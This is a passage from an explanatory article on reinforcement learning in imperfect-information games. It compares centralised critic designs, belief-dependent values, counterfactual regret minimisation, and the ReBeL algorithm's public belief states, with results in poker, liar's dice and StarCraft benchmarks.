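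The Nash Q-Network need not have this bias. In the model that Xie and colleagues define, the next pair of observations depends only on the current pair and the two actions, and each policy uses only its player's current observation. A critic that accurately evaluates current play is then correct on average for each player, and the errors in the policies come from solving the critic's matrices with full information. But because the policies have no memory, they cannot use the opponent's earlier moves to infer what the opponent knows.

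### What experiments with these critics found

In most of Lyu and colleagues' tests, critics given only one agent's history performed about as well as joint critics, which are given all agents' histories. Where the results differed, own-history critics usually did better. In Dec-Tiger, agents trained with the joint critic stopped listening and immediately opened an agreed door, which earns −15 on average, and they did worse than agents trained with own-history critics. In a game where agents chase a moving target, the joint critic fell further behind as the grid grew to 12 by 12 squares.

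State critics did best in most scenarios of a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft. Units see nearby events, and Lyu and colleagues found that those further away rarely affect what a unit should do, so the state critics' bias is small. In a predator-prey game, critics given both the histories and the state clearly outperformed the others. Lyu and colleagues recommend this combination for an unfamiliar task because it is unbiased and usually easier to learn than a history critic, although in theory it has higher variance.

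The biased state critic succeeded in one game, in which two agents push a box to a near target worth 10 or a far one worth 100. It was the only one of the three types of centralised critic whose agents learned to choose the far target, because the bias happened to move them out of a poor equilibrium. These experiments measured the team's reward, so they give no evidence about exploitability.

Later single-agent research has made the case for giving the critic extra information more precise. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) proved that, for critics that are linear in their weights, giving the critic the state removes error terms that arise when the agent's memory cannot tell different situations apart. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) showed that the gradient stays unbiased when the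 extra input is any signal that depends on the state, not just the full state. In its experiments, well-chosen signals matched or outperformed the full state.

Leaving out information can cause a large error even in a simple problem. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) studies an agent that controls one quantity while a hidden one disturbs it. The best policy without memory has a cost only 10.4% higher than that of the best possible controller. But with a critic that receives only the current observation, the average update stops at a policy whose cost is 35% higher than that of the best memoryless policy. The critic overestimates how sharply cost rises with the visible quantity by a factor of 15, because its estimate includes the effect of the hidden disturbance. With a full-state critic, the average update would stop at the best memoryless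 policy.

Gözel's result is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' support for own-history critics, because a single observation contains much less information than a full history. In Gözel's deep-learning experiments, though, adding memory did not help, whereas making the learner look further ahead before relying on its own value estimates improved results.

### Values that depend on beliefs

Better critics improve the gradient, but a method that solves stage games needs values that remain correct when information is hidden. In the game with the hidden draw, let $p$ be the probability that the minimiser assigns to the first matrix. Against the best plan, left concedes $3p$ and right concedes $1-p$, so the position is worth

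$$V(p) = \min(3p,\ 1-p).$$

The value is 0.5 at $p = 1/2$, 0.75 at $p = 1/4$, and 0 if the minimiser is certain of the draw. The critic with both observations gives 0 for every belief, because it evaluates only the two cases in which the minimiser knows the draw.

Beliefs depend in turn on earlier play. Suppose the maximiser can first make a visible move that gains it 0.2 if the first matrix is in play and loses it 0.2 if the second is. If full-information values are used for what follows, the maximiser should make the move exactly when it sees the first matrix, for an average gain of 0.1. But playing this way reveals the draw, so the minimiser concedes nothing afterwards. A maximiser that never makes the move keeps the 0.5. The move's value with the first matrix therefore depends on how often the maximiser would have made it with the second.

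*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same difficulty with a version of rock, paper, scissors that doubles the stakes whenever someone shows scissors. The optimal strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Every gesture is worth 0 at this equilibrium, so a program that looks one move ahead using equilibrium values computes three zeros and cannot recover the probabilities from them.

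### Regret over information sets

One solution is to choose strategies for information sets instead of states. An information set contains all the situations that a player cannot tell apart. In the hidden-draw game, the maximiser has two information sets, one for each matrix, and the minimiser has one.

At every information set, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) applies regret matching, the method that the Diplomacy agent DORA used on its small matrices. CFR compares actions by adding up each action's payoffs over all the situations in the set, weighting each situation by how likely chance and the opponent make it.

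If both players start by choosing uniformly at random, left concedes $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 3 = 0.75$ on average and right concedes 0.25. From the second iteration on, the minimiser always plays right, and the maximiser matches its row to the draw. The minimiser's average strategy after $T$ iterations plays left with probability $1/(2T)$, so after 100 iterations that strategy concedes 0.505. CFR succeeds where copying failed because it combines the two draws before the minimiser chooses a column.

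CFR settles immediately in this game, but in general its guarantee covers only the average strategy, not the last iterate. The ordinary version also stores a strategy for every information set, which is impossible in large games. The policy gradient methods in Rudolph and colleagues' 2025 comparison use neural networks instead of a table of strategies, and they also learn from payoffs averaged over what the player cannot see.

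### Public belief states

A second solution makes the beliefs part of the state. Brown and colleagues explain it with a game in which each player privately receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. The player whose turn it is announces the probability of each action for every card they might hold, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for the true card. Everyone can then update their beliefs about both cards with Bayes' rule.

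The players have the same strategic choices as before, but neither now knows anything the other doesn't. A position, called a public belief state, consists of the public events so far and 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might hold. In a two-player zero-sum game, each public belief state has a unique value, so a network can learn to predict that value. The public events alone do not determine a value, as Brown and colleagues point out, so the network's input has to include the probabilities.

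An announcement in this game consists of 156 probabilities, three for each card, so a program cannot list the possible announcements in a matrix. Brown and colleagues' algorithm, ReBeL, uses CFR instead:

1. Starting from the current public belief state, it builds the part of the game that covers the next few moves.
2. It runs CFR on this part. At the positions where the part ends, a value network predicts the payoff for each private hand. The beliefs there depend on the current strategies, so the program recomputes these predictions on every iteration.
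3. It averages the resulting values over the iterations and uses them to train the network's prediction for the starting position.
4. It picks a random iteration, follows that iteration's strategies to the end of the part, and starts again from there.

With an idealised value network, the error is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ iterations of CFR, so halving the bound takes four times as many iterations.

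During real play, the opponent's strategy is unknown, so ReBeL has to assume one. A small error in this assumption could lead to large losses. In the modified rock, paper, scissors, suppose CFR returns 40.01% rock and 39.99% paper for the opponent. The best response is to play paper every time, which loses to scissors. ReBeL therefore picks a random iteration during play as well, and assumes that both players follow that iteration's strategies. It may still play paper with certainty in one game, but averaged over the random choice of iteration, its play approximates an equilibrium.

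In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker, ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim by 0.165 big blinds per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 0.069. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.) Brown and colleagues measured exploitability in smaller games. In three versions of liar's dice, ReBeL's exploitability was at most 0.015 to 0.024 per player, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for CFR on the full game. In a shortened form of poker, ReBeL was about as exploitable as 125 iterations of CFR on the full game, whereas a value network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful.

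ReBeL used up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each to generate its training games. It also needs the rules of the game to simulate moves and update beliefs, whereas Nash-DQN and the Nash Q-Network learn from sampled play. The input to ReBeL's network grows with the number of private situations that the public events leave possible. In Texas hold'em, each player can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards. In Recon Chess, where players see little of each other's moves, the number of possible situations is unmanageable.

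*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) applies search that does not depend on shared public information to Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can reach, and reports superhuman play. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) searches with a learned model instead of known rules.
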